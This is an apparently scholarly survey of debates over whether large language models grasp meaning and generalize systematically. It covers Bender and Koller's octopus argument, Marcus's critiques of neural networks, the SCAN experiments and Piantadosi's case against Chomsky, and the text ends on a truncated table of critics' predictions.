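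There are good reasons to separate meaning from reference. "The morning star" and "the evening star" both refer to Venus, but people used both names long before anyone knew that. The logician Gottlob Frege said that such expressions share a reference but differ in sense, roughly the way each presents the object. *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (2025) uses this distinction to argue that whether models capture meaning depends on the theory of meaning. If meaning is only reference, models trained on text lack it, but their internal representations may well carry something like sense.

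Bender and Koller have a partial defence, because their definition relies on intent and allows intents about imaginary things. Conceptual role also has a problem. If every message on the cable used "left" and "right" symmetrically, O could learn that they are opposites but not which is which. Real text breaks the symmetry with facts such as the British driving on the left, but these only tie "left" to more words. This will not satisfy a philosopher who thinks meaning must eventually connect to the world, but Piantadosi and Hill would say that much of human meaning works this way too.

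### Replies that accept the definition

Others agree that meaning has to connect with the world but argue that a model can have such a connection. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, look for it in the community of speakers. The philosopher Hilary Putnam admitted that he couldn't tell an elm from a beech, yet his word "elm" still referred to elms, because other speakers could tell them apart and he used the word as they did. A model's words also come from people who have seen elms. But a parrot that squawks "elm" presumably refers to nothing, so this reply depends on whether a model uses words as a member of the community, as Putnam did, or merely repeats them.

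Another reply starts from what happens inside networks. In 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small network on lists of moves in the board game Othello, such as "F5, D6, C3", without giving it the rules or showing it a board. They could then read the state of the board from the network's internal activity. To check that the network used this information, they altered the activity to match a slightly different board, and the network's predictions shifted to moves that were legal on that board. Anthropic's researchers ran a similar test in 2025 on Claude 3.5 Haiku, which completed "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". When they replaced the internal features for Texas with those for California, the output changed to "Sacramento".

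These experiments count against the 2021 paper's claim that a model's text is not grounded in "any model of the world". They weaken the octopus argument less, because a list of Othello moves completely determines the board, whereas a conversation rarely determines the situation it is about. The Othello network also had no way to connect its internal board with a real one.

Research that compares text with images bears more directly on the original argument. Bender and Koller imagined a model that trains on English text and a large collection of photographs, with nothing to link them, and then has to answer questions about a picture. They held that the text contains no information about what its words refer to in the world. But *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) reviews evidence that researchers can map a language model's representations of words onto a vision model's representations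 of pictures well enough to find the right picture for a word. Text therefore seems to contain much information about how the visible world is organized. If O's statistics had this structure, he might be able to identify many objects after seeing only a few labeled examples. He would still need those few unless the two structures matched well enough to align without examples.

There are limits to what text can convey, and Cheng and Cotterell (2026), in *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora*, derive one. Let $M$ be the meaning a speaker intends, $U$ the utterance and $C$ the context. The listener's uncertainty about the meaning, given only the utterance, has two parts:

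$$H(M \mid U) = H(M \mid U, C) + I(M; C \mid U)$$

The first part is the uncertainty that remains even when the listener knows the context. The second is the amount that the context would resolve. If $p$ is the probability of recovering the right meaning from the utterance alone, and there are $|\mathcal{M}|$ possible meanings, then

$$p \le 1 - \frac{H(M \mid U) - H_2(p)}{\log(|\mathcal{M}| - 1)}$$

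where $H_2(p)$ is the uncertainty of a yes-or-no event with probability $p$. For example, Mandarin speakers often leave out the subject of a sentence. Suppose that someone says the equivalent of "went home" and could equally well mean any of four people. The uncertainty is 2 bits, and the formula gives a ceiling of exactly one in four. No amount of training on text can raise it.

This result supports Bender and Koller's point that listeners need to know the situation as well as the words, but a person who saw only that sentence would face the same limit. Cheng and Cotterell also count earlier conversation as part of the context, and a chatbot receives that conversation as text. The result therefore shows a limit on what anyone can recover from an isolated utterance, not that a model trained on text fails to learn what "home" means.

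The last reply concerns what developers now train models on, and Bender and Koller conceded most of it in advance. They wrote that their arguments don't apply to systems whose further training specifies how pieces of text relate in meaning, and that a learner could conceivably acquire meaning from text paired with photographs or with signs of whether communication had succeeded. Many models now train on images with text. When contractors rank a model's responses, they provide information about what the person making the request wanted. A reasoning model that learns from running its code gets the program results that the imagined Java learner lacked. Cheng and Cotterell call the 2020 scepticism prescient in some respects because the most capable models no longer learn from text alone.

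That is a fair compliment, but it means Bender's 2020 argument no longer supports her present view. To say in 2026 that chatbots only manipulate form, she needs another reason why images, feedback and the results of actions don't provide the missing connection. She could argue that a reward only changes which words the model produces, and that nobody shares attention with it as a parent does with a child. Her encyclopedia article doesn't develop this argument, and discusses human feedback mainly as an example of the hidden labour behind AI.

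## The case that neural networks cannot reason without symbols

In the old dispute over symbols and networks, Gary Marcus takes the symbolic view, which holds that thought requires explicit symbols and rules that apply to any item of a kind. Connectionists hold that neural networks are good models of the mind. In the 1980s, when networks were tiny, supporters of the symbolic view argued only that networks were poor theories of human thought, but some came to expect that networks would also fail as working machines.

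### The English past tense

Children learning English usually start with a few common past tenses, mostly irregular ones such as "came" and "went", and get them right. Later they begin to say "comed" or "camed". Around the same time, they can form the past tense of a verb they have never heard. If an adult gets them to call some action "rick", they tend to say someone "ricked". Many psychologists took this as strong evidence that children had learned a rule, "add -ed", and were applying it too widely. Children eventually return to the correct irregular forms.

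In 1986, Rumelhart and McClelland, in *On Learning the Past Tenses of English Verbs*, offered an explanation of how past tenses could be learned without a stored rule. Their network had one set of units for the sounds of a verb's root and another for the sounds of its past tense. Every unit in the first set was connected to every unit in the second, and all the connections started at zero. For each verb, the training program compared the network's output with the correct form and slightly adjusted the connections to any unit that was wrong. The trained network formed many regular and irregular past tenses correctly and made some of the same mistakes as children. Rumelhart and McClelland compared the network to a honeycomb, whose regular pattern can be described by a rule but forms without one, as balls of wax press against one another.

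The psychologist Steven Pinker and the linguist Alan Prince published a long rebuttal in 1988. Among other objections, they pointed out that the network turned "mail" into "membled" and "tour" into "toureder", errors that children rarely if ever make. They argued that people form regular past tenses with a rule and memorize the irregular ones, occasionally extending their patterns by analogy. According to *Are we there yet?* (2019), these arguments were so influential that many linguists dismissed neural networks altogether.

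Pinker and Prince concluded a lot from the failures of one small model. Kirov and Cotterell (2018), in *Recurrent Neural Networks in Linguistic Theory*, retested the past tense with the kind of network then used for machine translation, and found that most of Pinker and Prince's criticisms no longer applied. This doesn't show that children work the same way. McClelland and Patterson, in *Rules or Connections in Past-Tense Inflections*, described what evidence from people could settle that question. If the rule account is right, children should acquire the regular past tense suddenly and apply it uniformly, whatever a verb sounds like or means, and brain damage should be able to disrupt the rule separately from memory. The network account predicts the opposite on all three points.

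### Systematicity

The philosopher Jerry Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn made a more general argument in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988). They observed that any English speaker who can say that John loves the girl can also say that the girl loves John, and that the same is true of thinking these things. They called this property systematicity. Someone who had learned English from an enormous phrase book wouldn't have it, because one can memorize any entry without the others. Fodor and Pylyshyn explained systematicity by arguing that the two thoughts consist of the same parts in a different arrangement, so a mind that can build one can build the other.

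Inference is systematic too. A person who concludes that John went to the store from "John and Mary went to the store" will also conclude it from a sentence that adds a third or fourth name. But nothing about networks in general prevents a connectionist from designing one with a unit for each of these sentences and connecting the units for two and four names, but not three, to the conclusion.

Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted that networks can produce virtually any pattern of outputs from inputs, including all of these inferences, though often only with very many units. They objected that connectionism allows unsystematic minds as readily as systematic ones, and so can't explain why all the minds we know are systematic. They added that connectionists could still propose that a network implements a symbolic system, much as transistors implement a computer program. The symbolic theory would then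 still describe the mind, and the network model would describe its hardware.

This is an explanatory claim in the sense of the first section, and a good one against the networks of 1988. But they also wrote that on connectionist principles, gaps in competence "should proliferate arbitrarily", which is close to a prediction when applied to a machine rather than a mind.

### The even-number experiment

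Marcus tested this worry in 1997, as he describes in *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* (2018). He trained small networks to copy numbers, so that the right output for 12 was 12. The networks received the numbers in binary, with one input unit and one output unit for each digit. He trained them only on even numbers. They then copied some even numbers that they had not been trained on, such as 6 (0110) and 14 (1110), but failed on every odd number. Given 15 (1111), a network would answer 14 (1110).

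The reason is visible in the digits. An even number ends in 0 in binary, so the last digit was never 1 in training. Training of this kind changes each connection by an amount

$$\Delta w_{ij} = \eta\, \delta_j\, x_i$$

where $x_i$ is the activity of the unit the connection comes from, $\delta_j$ measures the error at the unit it goes to, and $\eta$ sets the size of the step. For the last input unit, $x_i$ was 0 in every example, so its connections never changed at all. Meanwhile the last output unit was learning to stay off, since that was always the right answer. When 15 arrived, the network copied the first three digits and turned off the last.

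The network's answer was consistent with its training, because "copy the number" and "copy the first three digits and write 0" both fit every example it had seen. But a person who had to guess would almost certainly choose the first rule. Marcus thought people can do this because they represent a relation such as $f(x) = x$ with a variable, $x$, that stands for any number, including numbers they have never seen. His evidence included an experiment in which seven-month-old infants picked up an abstract pattern from a few examples in two minutes and recognized it in new words. He concluded that networks can interpolate within the "training space", the region around their examples, but can't extrapolate beyond it. Adding more units or layers made no difference.

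The result is sound, but it depends on a design in which each digit has its own connections, so nothing the network learns about the third digit carries over to the fourth. Marcus noted that convolution, which applies the same connections at every place in an image, solves one class of such problems. The transformer, the design behind today's LLMs, also reuses its weights at every position in a text. This removes the obstacle in the 1997 networks, though it doesn't guarantee extrapolation.

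### SCAN

Twenty years later, the psychologist Brenden Lake and the computational linguist Marco Baroni tested whether newer networks had overcome the problem. They focused on compositional generalization, the ability to understand or produce new combinations of familiar parts. Someone who learns a new verb, "dax", immediately understands "dax twice". *Generalization without Systematicity* (Lake and Baroni, 2017) tests networks for this ability with SCAN, a miniature language of 13 words and 20,910 possible commands, each with one correct sequence of actions. "Jump left", for instance, means turn left and then jump.

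They trained 180 designs of recurrent network, the kind that then led machine translation, and repeated each training run five times. They also varied how the test commands differed from the training commands:

| Test | What was new in the test commands | Best average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random split | Particular combinations of familiar pieces | 99.8% |
| Length | Sequences of 24 to 48 actions, after training on at most 22 | 20.8% |
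| "Turn left" | Combinations with "turn left", which training gave only on its own | 90.3% |
| "Jump" | Combinations with "jump", which training gave only on its own | 1.2% |

"Turn left" was easy for the networks because left turns occurred in the answers to many other commands, such as "walk left". A jump occurred only in the answer to the bare command "jump", so the networks had no examples of jumping as part of a longer sequence. They had learned "walk twice", "run twice" and "look twice", but could apply almost none of this to "jump". Strangely, one network could carry out "jump right and turn left twice" but not "jump right and turn left".

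Lake and Baroni concluded that the networks could not extract rules such as

$$\text{translate}(x \text{ twice}) = \text{translate}(x)\ \text{translate}(x)$$

in which $x$ stands for any command. This is Marcus's variable again. They conceded that the "jump" test might be unfair, since nothing had told the networks that jumping is the same sort of action as walking. But after they added eight combinations with "jump" to the training, accuracy on the rest was still only 38.3%, and it took 32 to reach 88.4%.

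*Jump to better conclusions* (2018) responded that SCAN does not necessarily test strong generalization. *Rearranging the Familiar* (2018), a follow-up from Lake and Baroni's group, tested networks on new combinations of words that had each appeared in other combinations before. The networks generalized considerably better, but still not as a rule-based system would.

### Marcus's 2018 appraisal

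Marcus cited the SCAN results as confirmation of what he had long expected. His appraisal covered deep learning, meaning neural networks with many layers, and listed ten limits:

1. It needs too much data. A person who hears that a "schmister" is a sister aged between 10 and 21 can use the word at once, whereas deep learning had no mechanism for learning from a definition.
2. What it learns is shallow and transfers poorly. A program that had mastered the Atari game Breakout failed when researchers changed the height of the paddle.
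3. It has no natural way to represent hierarchical structure, such as a clause inside a sentence.
4. It struggles with open-ended inference. A system that can't tell "John promised Mary to leave" from "John promised to leave Mary" can't work out who is leaving.
5. It is opaque, because nobody can read off what its millions of weights stand for.
6. It makes little use of prior knowledge. Networks learned about falling towers from pixels, although physicists could have supplied Newton's laws.
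7. It does not inherently distinguish causes from correlations. Children's vocabulary grows with their height, but height doesn't teach them words.
8. It assumes a stable world, and so works better for the game of Go than for politics or economics.
9. Its answers can't be fully trusted. Researchers had made a 3D-printed turtle that an image classifier took for a rifle.
10. It is hard to engineer with, because nobody can guarantee how a component will behave on new data.

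He attached "thus far" to nine of the ten, so most of them describe the systems of 2018 rather than set permanent limits. They also vary in kind, since a system could reason very well and still be opaque or hard to build on. The remark about definitions concerns performance, and it was out of date by 2020, when GPT-3 could use a made-up word after a single definition.

Marcus thought that many of these ten problems, including the need for data and the trouble with inference, came from the failure he had found in 1997. Deep learning still had no general way to go beyond the training space, and this was his main reason for thinking researchers would have to look elsewhere. He still wanted them to use neural networks, which he compared to a power screwdriver in a job that also needs hammers and wrenches. He recommended neurosymbolic systems, which join a neural network to explicit symbolic machinery.

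### From a theory of the mind to an expectation about machines

By this point the argument had three steps:

1. People generalize systematically because their minds apply rules to variables.
2. A network that learns from examples has no rules or variables, unless someone builds them in.
3. So such a network will fail at tasks that require systematic generalization.

The argument starts with a theory of the human mind and ends with an expectation about machines. Marcus had worked on both. He researched the past tense with Pinker in the early 1990s, and in 2012 he wrote in The New Yorker that deep learning was likely to have trouble with ideas such as "sibling" and "identical to". His networks had failed to learn the "identical to" relation.

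The second step is the vulnerable one. It could mean that nobody programs rules into an LLM, which is true, or that a trained LLM contains nothing that works like a rule, which doesn't follow. Fodor and Pylyshyn had explicitly allowed for networks that implement symbolic systems, but they did not discuss whether training alone might produce one. If it can, step 2 is false in the sense that the conclusion needs. If a network generalizes well without anything like rules, step 2 may be true, but step 3 doesn't follow from it. The expectation fails in both cases, and only looking inside the network would show which one applies.

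Lake and Baroni held the same theory of the mind and also thought that networks lacked rules, but in 2017 they suggested ways networks might acquire them. One was to train a network on many small tasks governed by similar rules, so that it would learn how to learn such rules.

### Later results on compositional generalization

The SCAN result held for about five years. Researchers had already solved the test, but with networks that had extra symbolic machinery and trained on more than 15,000 of its commands. Zhou, Schärli and colleagues (2022), in *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used only a version of GPT-3 and 22 worked examples. Eight of the examples showed how to break a long command into shorter ones. "Look around right thrice", for instance, becomes "look right", then "look around right", then the whole phrase. The other 14 showed how to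 translate short commands. The model then translated each piece in turn, with its earlier answers included in its prompt. It got 99.7% of the length test right, against about 16% when it had to translate the whole command at once. Some of its 13 errors look like arithmetic mistakes. In one, it repeated a pair of actions 9 times instead of 12 (4 times 3).

The model probably hadn't memorized the answers, since it did so badly without the decomposition. But it didn't discover the rules either, because Zhou and colleagues chose examples that covered the meaning of every SCAN command. This was feasible because a grammar of only 20 rules generates all the commands, as *Compositional Semantic Parsing with Large Language Models* (2022) points out. They also let the model write "LOOK" * 2 for two looks and used a script to expand this, although the model could do the expansion almost perfectly itself.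 So the experiment showed that a network could apply rules to new cases, which the symbolic argument had put in doubt. It left open whether a network could find the rules for itself.

In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, Lake and Baroni (2023) carried out a suggestion they had made in 2017. They trained a standard transformer on a long series of small invented languages, each with its own randomly generated rules. For each language, the network received a few example instructions with their meanings and had to interpret a new one. They then tested the network and 25 people on a new language. The people gave exactly the answer the rules required 80.7% of the time, and the network did so 82.4% of the time. When the researchers took the network's most probable answer instead of sampling, the best of ten training runs made no errors. A transformer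 trained with a variant of this method also had an error rate below 1% on the SCAN tests that involve new words, including "jump".

Lake and Baroni present this as an answer to Fodor and Pylyshyn, and it is a convincing reply to the claim that networks can't be systematic, since the network had no symbolic parts. The human results also count a little against step 1, because people broke the rules about a fifth of the time. Some of their errors followed a pattern, such as giving every word exactly one symbol. The network made similar errors, but that is weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers had put such errors into its training at roughly the human rate. Fodor and Pylyshyn's original complaint still partly holds. An ordinary transformer without this special training matched people much less well, so the systematicity came from the training and the architecture did not guarantee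 it.

The experiment also did not test new sentence structures or show that LLMs had the same skill. According to Devitt, who wrote New York University's announcement of the result, GPT-4 did worse than both the people and the specially trained network. Baroni said that LLMs "still struggle" with compositional generalization, though they had improved.

Recent tests are harder, partly because SCAN was easy in a way its designers had not intended. Qi, Ye and Bian observe in *What Do Current Systematic Generalization Tasks Miss?* (2026) that a SCAN command already states the actions and their order. In their own test, a network sees two grids of digits and has to find a series of moves, such as shifting a row or rotating a block, that turns one into the other. The moves can partly cancel each other, which hides how the change came about. Their largest network solved 79.6% of ordinary new problems,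 55.3% of problems with many such interactions, and 15.8% of the hardest group, where the intended solutions had 9 to 12 moves. When they supplied all but the last move, as SCAN in effect does, the score returned to about the ordinary level. The results are weak evidence of what an LLM could do, because these were small transformers with at most 88 million parameters, trained on nothing else, and larger networks did better on every part of the test.

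In *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*, published in November 2026, Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab accept that language models are still unreliable at compositional generalization, even though some can solve problems that people can't. They trained an open LLM with 30 billion parameters on short versions of tasks, such as answering questions about a long list of items, and tested it on versions 2 to 64 times longer. On its own, the model improved on the short tasks but much less on the long ones. They then placed it in a harness, the software that surrounds a model and controls what it receives. This harness kept the long text in a file and let the model write code that passed short pieces to fresh copies of itself. With the harness, the gains on short tasks largely carried over to long ones, because each copy received only a piece of familiar size.

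The result gives both sides some support. Zhang and colleagues call the harness neurosymbolic, and it worked where the network alone did not, much as Marcus would have expected. But the model learned by trial and error how to divide up the work, whereas four years earlier Zhou and colleagues had needed to demonstrate this by hand.

### The symbolic side's reply

Marcus repeated the even-number result in *'Not on the Best Path'*, an interview with Hoffmann for Communications of the ACM soon after the 2024 Nobel Prizes. He said that current networks still have the same problem, in that they do well near their training data but break down far from it. He cited a recent paper by six Apple researchers, and river-crossing puzzles in which models gave absurd solutions that only resembled the right one.

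This reply is hard to test because "near" and "far" are hard to measure for a model trained on much of the web. In 1997 Marcus knew which numbers the network had been trained on, so he could predict which ones it would get wrong. The training data of commercial LLMs are secret, so one can always attribute a success to similar examples in the data and a failure to their absence. The argument would be easier to test if its supporters said beforehand which problems lie outside the training space. SCAN did this for small networks, and so do Zhang and colleagues' longer tasks.

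Marcus also counts some of AI's best results as successes for his view. He describes AlphaFold, the protein-structure system whose creators shared a Nobel Prize in 2024, as neurosymbolic. An LLM that writes and runs code could also be called neurosymbolic, although whether it supports the symbolic view depends on how much the code contributes to the result.

The last reply comes from Fodor and Pylyshyn themselves. If a trained network generalizes systematically, perhaps it does so because training has built a symbolic system inside it, in which case they were right about what thinking requires. Researchers may yet show this by examining networks. That would be a success for the symbolic theory of thought, but it would not support the prediction that networks would fail until engineers added symbols.

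## The linguists and cognitive scientists who took the opposite view

Many linguists and psychologists never expected neural networks to fail at language. Connectionists had argued since the 1980s that a network could learn grammar from examples, and some linguists thought children did something similar. When LLMs began to write fluent English, scholars from these traditions were much more willing than generative linguists to call it a success for their own ideas.

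### Learning grammar from use

Jeffrey Elman's 1990 network, like today's LLMs, learned by predicting the next word. Its training data didn't label words as nouns or verbs. After training, Elman recorded the network's internal activity for each word and grouped the words that produced similar activity. The words separated into nouns and verbs, and the nouns divided further into living things and objects. "Man" and "woman" come before the same verbs, so representing them similarly helps the network predict the next word.

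Usage-based linguists came to a similar view by studying speakers. Michael Tomasello argued that children start with particular phrases they have heard and gradually generalize from them, without an innate grammar. Adele Goldberg argued that speakers' knowledge of grammar consists of constructions, learned pairings of a form with a meaning or use. One example is "a beautiful five days in New York". "A days" is ungrammatical, but "a" is acceptable here because an adjective and a number come between the two words. People presumably learn this pattern by hearing it, and usage-based linguists think they learn the rest of grammar in much the same way.

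LLMs fit this tradition well. *Language is more than text* (2023) quotes Contreras Kallens, Kristensen-McLachlan and Christiansen, who concluded from LLMs' success that a learner can acquire grammatical language "without the need for a built-in grammar". But Tomasello also holds that children learn by working out what other people intend, and a model trained only on text cannot observe people.

Even scholars who favoured statistical learning had not foreseen how well it would work. *How Linguistics Learned to Stop Worrying and Love the Language Models* quotes Chater and colleagues, who wrote in 2006 that connectionist simulations of language learning often scale poorly. In 2011 Tenenbaum and colleagues cited a strong consensus that thought needs symbols. One of the best networks that year produced phrases such as "consistent street forests". Connectionist and usage-based theories made it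 easier to accept LLMs once they existed, but few people had used those theories to predict them.

### Piantadosi's case against Chomsky

Steven Piantadosi made the most aggressive case for this side in *Modern language models refute Chomsky's approach to language* (2024), a chapter he first circulated in 2023. He argues that generative linguists had declared certain innate principles necessary for learning grammar. Developers built none of these principles into LLMs, which learned to write grammatically anyway.

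Piantadosi particularly disputed arguments that such learning was impossible. Chomsky had said that nobody could seriously propose that a child learns $10^9$ parameters in a childhood of $10^8$ seconds (about three years). Piantadosi replied that a learner can adjust millions of parameters at once after a single sentence with its subject before its verb, and that many parameters never need an exact value.

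Kodner, Payne and Heinz (2023), in *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century*, answered that LLMs are not blank slates. They cited an experiment that trained several kinds of network on data that fitted both a rule about structure and a rule about word order. Transformers apparently learned the structural rule, while some other designs learned the word-order rule, so the architecture itself contributes biases. Kodner and colleagues suggested that such biases are a form of universal grammar. This stretches the term too far. Every learner has some biases, and universal grammar is interesting because it is the hypothesis that people have biases specific to language. Piantadosi makes much the same reply.

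Their objection about data is stronger. By their figures, children hear at most about ten million words a year, or 30 million by the age of three. GPT-3 trained on about 300 billion tokens, some 10,000 times as many. They argue that a system that needs so much more data is solving a different problem from the child's. Piantadosi accepts that the gap is large but suspects that most of the extra text teaches models about meaning and the world rather than about syntax. He made the testable prediction that networks would learn from small amounts of data after minor changes to their design.

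Roni Katzir's version of the objection is a reasonable explanatory claim, and better performance can't refute it. He compared what a model and a person learn from the same amount of text. He argued that the comparison doesn't change if a later GPT masters some rule after reading far more than any child hears.

Piantadosi also argued that a trained model is a scientific theory. He imagined a physicist who doesn't know whether gravity weakens with distance or with distance squared, and who writes one equation that covers both:

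$$F(r, \alpha) = \alpha \cdot \frac{1}{r} + (1 - \alpha) \cdot \frac{1}{r^2}$$

If the measurements fit best when $\alpha$ is close to 0, the physicist has found evidence for distance squared. Fitting the parameter compared two theories. Training an LLM, he argued, compares a vast number of possible theories of language in the same way, although it is hard to tell from the weights which theory fit best.

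Kodner and colleagues objected that the physicist in this example already had two theories that anyone could understand, and used the fitting only to choose between them. They argued that good prediction is not explanation, and compared LLMs to Ptolemy's astronomy, which put the Earth at the centre and kept adding circles until it predicted the planets better than Copernicus's first version did. Piantadosi answered that language may be like the stock market, too complicated for any theory that people would find satisfying. He may be right, but that would be a reason to expect less explanation from linguistics, not evidence that an LLM provides any.

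The two sides also disagreed about what a model's success shows. Kodner and colleagues, like Marcus, argued that correct behaviour doesn't reveal what produces it. In an example they borrowed from the philosopher Rosa Cao, two students pass an exam, but one of them cheated. Piantadosi agreed that success doesn't prove a model works as people do, but said that science seldom offers proof, and that a theory gains credibility when its predictions come true. How much it gains depends on how likely the same success would be if the theory were false. Suppose a model that learned grammar as people do would certainly write grammatical English, and one that learned it differently would do so half the time. Success then doubles the odds that the model learned as people do. If almost any large network would write grammatical English, success barely changes those odds. Nobody knows which of these cases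 is closer to the truth.

Katzir also drew on the distinction between competence and performance. People can often work out a sentence with nested clauses if they take longer, but ChatGPT failed again when he told it to think longer about one, so he concluded that its knowledge was at fault. Reasoning models do make good use of extra time, so his argument now applies to early ChatGPT rather than to LLMs in general.

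The other point concerns what human languages have in common. No known language has a word like the invented "gleeb", where "Gleeb boys smoke" would mean that there are more boys than smokers, although the idea is simple and the verb "outnumber" expresses it. Katzir saw nothing in LLMs that would explain this absence. Piantadosi replied that more general principles, not specific to language, might explain it.

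He also accused his critics of inconsistency because they had once said that grammar was impossible to learn without innate constraints, and now complained that LLMs learn too much, including languages no human speaks. The two positions are consistent, though, because a learner with weak preferences could learn more kinds of language but would also need more examples to settle on the right one.

### Separating language from thought

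*Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (Mahowald, Blank and colleagues, 2023) took a middle position. It distinguished formal competence, or getting the form of a language right, from functional competence, or using the language to do things in the world. Someone needs formal competence to say "The dogs in my bedroom are asleep" rather than "is asleep", and functional competence to realize that the listener should keep quiet.

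Mahowald and colleagues based the distinction on evidence about the brain. The brain areas that respond when people read or hear sentences do not respond when they do arithmetic, follow a logical argument or read computer code. Some people with severe aphasia, usually after a stroke, lose nearly all their language but can still play chess and solve arithmetic problems. Mahowald and colleagues concluded that it is a mistake to infer good thinking from good language, or bad language from bad thinking. Many critics of LLMs had made the second mistake by citing errors in arithmetic or common sense as evidence that the models had not learned English.

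They judged that LLMs had largely mastered the form of English. Models had even learned that "Surprising though I know it may be" is grammatical, although a search of 7 billion sentences found only 58 of that kind. Their functional competence was less consistent. A model could correctly use a sentence such as "the better the syntax, the better the semantics", yet when told that the syntax had improved, fail to infer that the semantics had too.

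This position conflicts with Chomsky's view that language is above all an instrument of thought, and Piantadosi used it to argue against him. Models have since become much better at reasoning, but this doesn't refute the argument, because GPT-2 showed that a system can write grammatically while reasoning badly.

Mahowald and colleagues' expectations about engineering have a more mixed record. They thought that next-word prediction alone would not reliably produce functional competence, and the largest gains in reasoning did come after developers added other kinds of training. They also suggested that successful systems would need to be modular, with separate machinery for language and thought. Reasoning models learned to solve hard mathematics problems through further training of the same network, without developers adding a separate module for reasoning. But Mahowald and colleagues allowed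 for modules that emerge inside a network during training, and nobody can tell from a model's answers alone whether that has happened.

### Futrell and Mahowald's middle path

Kyle Mahowald developed the argument further with Richard Futrell in *How Linguistics Learned to Stop Worrying and Love the Language Models*, which *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published in 2026 with 25 commentaries. They argue that LLMs can serve as "model systems", somewhat as fruit flies do in genetics, but do not replace linguistic theory.

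One of Futrell and Mahowald's reasons is that hard problems have few solutions. There are many ways to sort a list of numbers, so two programs that do it may have little in common. Vision has to satisfy many more constraints at once. When engineers trained a network only to recognize objects, its successive layers came to resemble successive stages of visual processing in the primate brain. Futrell and Mahowald expect something similar for language.

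They also think LLMs have changed the question of what a learner must start with. Very large networks can memorize their training data and still generalize well, apparently because they favour simple patterns without being limited to them. This challenges the traditional view that a learner who can consider too many grammars will choose a bad one, so something must rule most of them out in advance. In one experiment, networks trained only on sentences whose subject and verb were next to each other still preferred "The key to the cabinets is on the table" to the version with "are". People may therefore have innate preferences too, but ones that are weaker and less specific to language than generative linguists had assumed.

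The commentaries divided largely as one would expect. Bolhuis and colleagues rejected the whole argument. Lidz and Howitt argued in *LLMs are not children* that formal theory still explains both human languages and children's progress in learning them better than LLMs do. The psychologist Gary Lupyan held in *Large language models have learned to use language* that the models plainly work. Two specialists in distributional semantics, which studies a word's meaning through the words that appear near it, called LLMs the most advanced product of their field.

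Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, replied to all of them. They think many critics reason that LLMs can represent only strings of words because they learn from strings of words. By that logic, children, who learn from sounds, could represent only sounds. This is a good answer to the claim that LLMs can't in principle have grammatical structure, though it doesn't show how much they have.

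Philip Resnik made a more careful objection. He asked why anyone would expect aliens who learned English by reading everything ever written to have brains that work like ours. Sharks and dolphins both hunt, but sharks sense electric fields and dolphins use echoes. Futrell and Mahowald answered that dolphin scientists would still learn a great deal from a shark. They would learn what hunting requires, but they would have to study dolphins to find out how dolphins do it, which was Resnik's point. Kallini and Potts (2025), in *Language models as tools for investigating the distinction between possible and impossible*, accept that researchers must spell out how anything in a model corresponds to something in people.

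Tom McCoy's commentary does not fit the division neatly. He suggested that LLMs may succeed because they have learned the structures that generative linguists describe. Futrell and Mahowald agree that this would be a striking victory for generative linguistics, but say that researchers have yet to show it. They also argue that a connectionist from the 1980s could look at an LLM and say "I knew it could work", whereas a generative linguist could hardly do so. This comparison of the two traditions is fair, although the doubts of 2006 and 2011 suggest that few people knew the approach could work.

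### Hofstadter's change of mind

If scholars' traditions largely predict their verdicts, a verdict that goes against its author's theory is more informative. Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist known for his work on analogy, gave one in 2023. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979) he had traced the self to loops in which a system represents itself, and guessed that a program able to beat anyone at chess would need general intelligence. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997 without general intelligence. In a 2013 remark that Kodner and colleagues quote, Hofstadter said that Deep Blue's success revealed nothing about how people play chess. In 2022 he still thought GPT-3 was clueless, based on its answers to some nonsense questions.

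A year later, in an interview with Amy Jo Kim, he said that some of his core beliefs were collapsing. He had assumed that machines that could rival people were very far off. Successes at chess, Go and translation had weakened this belief, and the new language models overturned it. He was especially surprised that such fluent answers could come from a network in which signals travel only from input to output, because he had thought that thinking required loops. The model does loop in one sense, since it takes each word it has produced as input before producing the next. He now feared that AI would soon eclipse humanity, though he couldn't say whether "soon" meant five years or twenty.

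Hofstadter remained unenthusiastic about large language models. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach, and AI*, his Atlantic essay that July, he examined a passage in which GPT-4, writing as Hofstadter, explained why he had written his book. He found the explanation vague and unlike his real reasons, and he was dismayed that thoughtful people wanted such systems to write for them. He also did not have to withdraw his remark about Deep Blue, because it concerned how people think rather than what machines can do.

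In February 2026, four academics went further, arguing in the Nature comment *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* that current models already have general intelligence at the human level. They were the philosophers Eddy Keming Chen and David Danks, the machine-learning researcher Mikhail Belkin, and the linguist and computer scientist Leon Bergen. They pointed out that nobody expects a person to be perfect or to master every subject before counting as intelligent, and argued that a machine doesn't have to resemble a person either. Only one of the four is a linguist, so the comment is weak evidence of opinion in that field. Its conclusion also depends on judging intelligence by what a system can do.

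## Which of the critics' claims were predictions

In their 2023 Times essay, Chomsky and colleagues wrote that a "revelation of understanding" from AI "has not and will not", and in their view "cannot", occur while programs like ChatGPT dominate the field. "Has not" describes the situation in 2023, "will not" is a prediction, and "cannot" is a claim about what is possible in principle. Each claim calls for different evidence, but no one can judge any of them without first deciding what would count as a revelation of understanding.

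Bender and Koller made a plainer prediction in passing, as Michael Guerzhoy of the University of Toronto points out in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (2026). After GPT-2 failed to complete "Three plus five equals", they wrote that the problem was beyond GPT-2 and, they would argue, "any pure LM".

Marcus's best-known claim is the title of his essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, which Nautilus published in 2022, eight months before ChatGPT was released. He later told Communications of the ACM that the essay was about why scaling (using larger models and more data) wouldn't lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with the full range of human abilities. The critics' most formal claim is a theorem about learning from data in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024).

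| Claim | Kind | Systems covered | Deadline | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Ineradicable defects" (Chomsky and colleagues) | In-principle | Machine learning programs like ChatGPT | None | A program of this sort without the defects they list |
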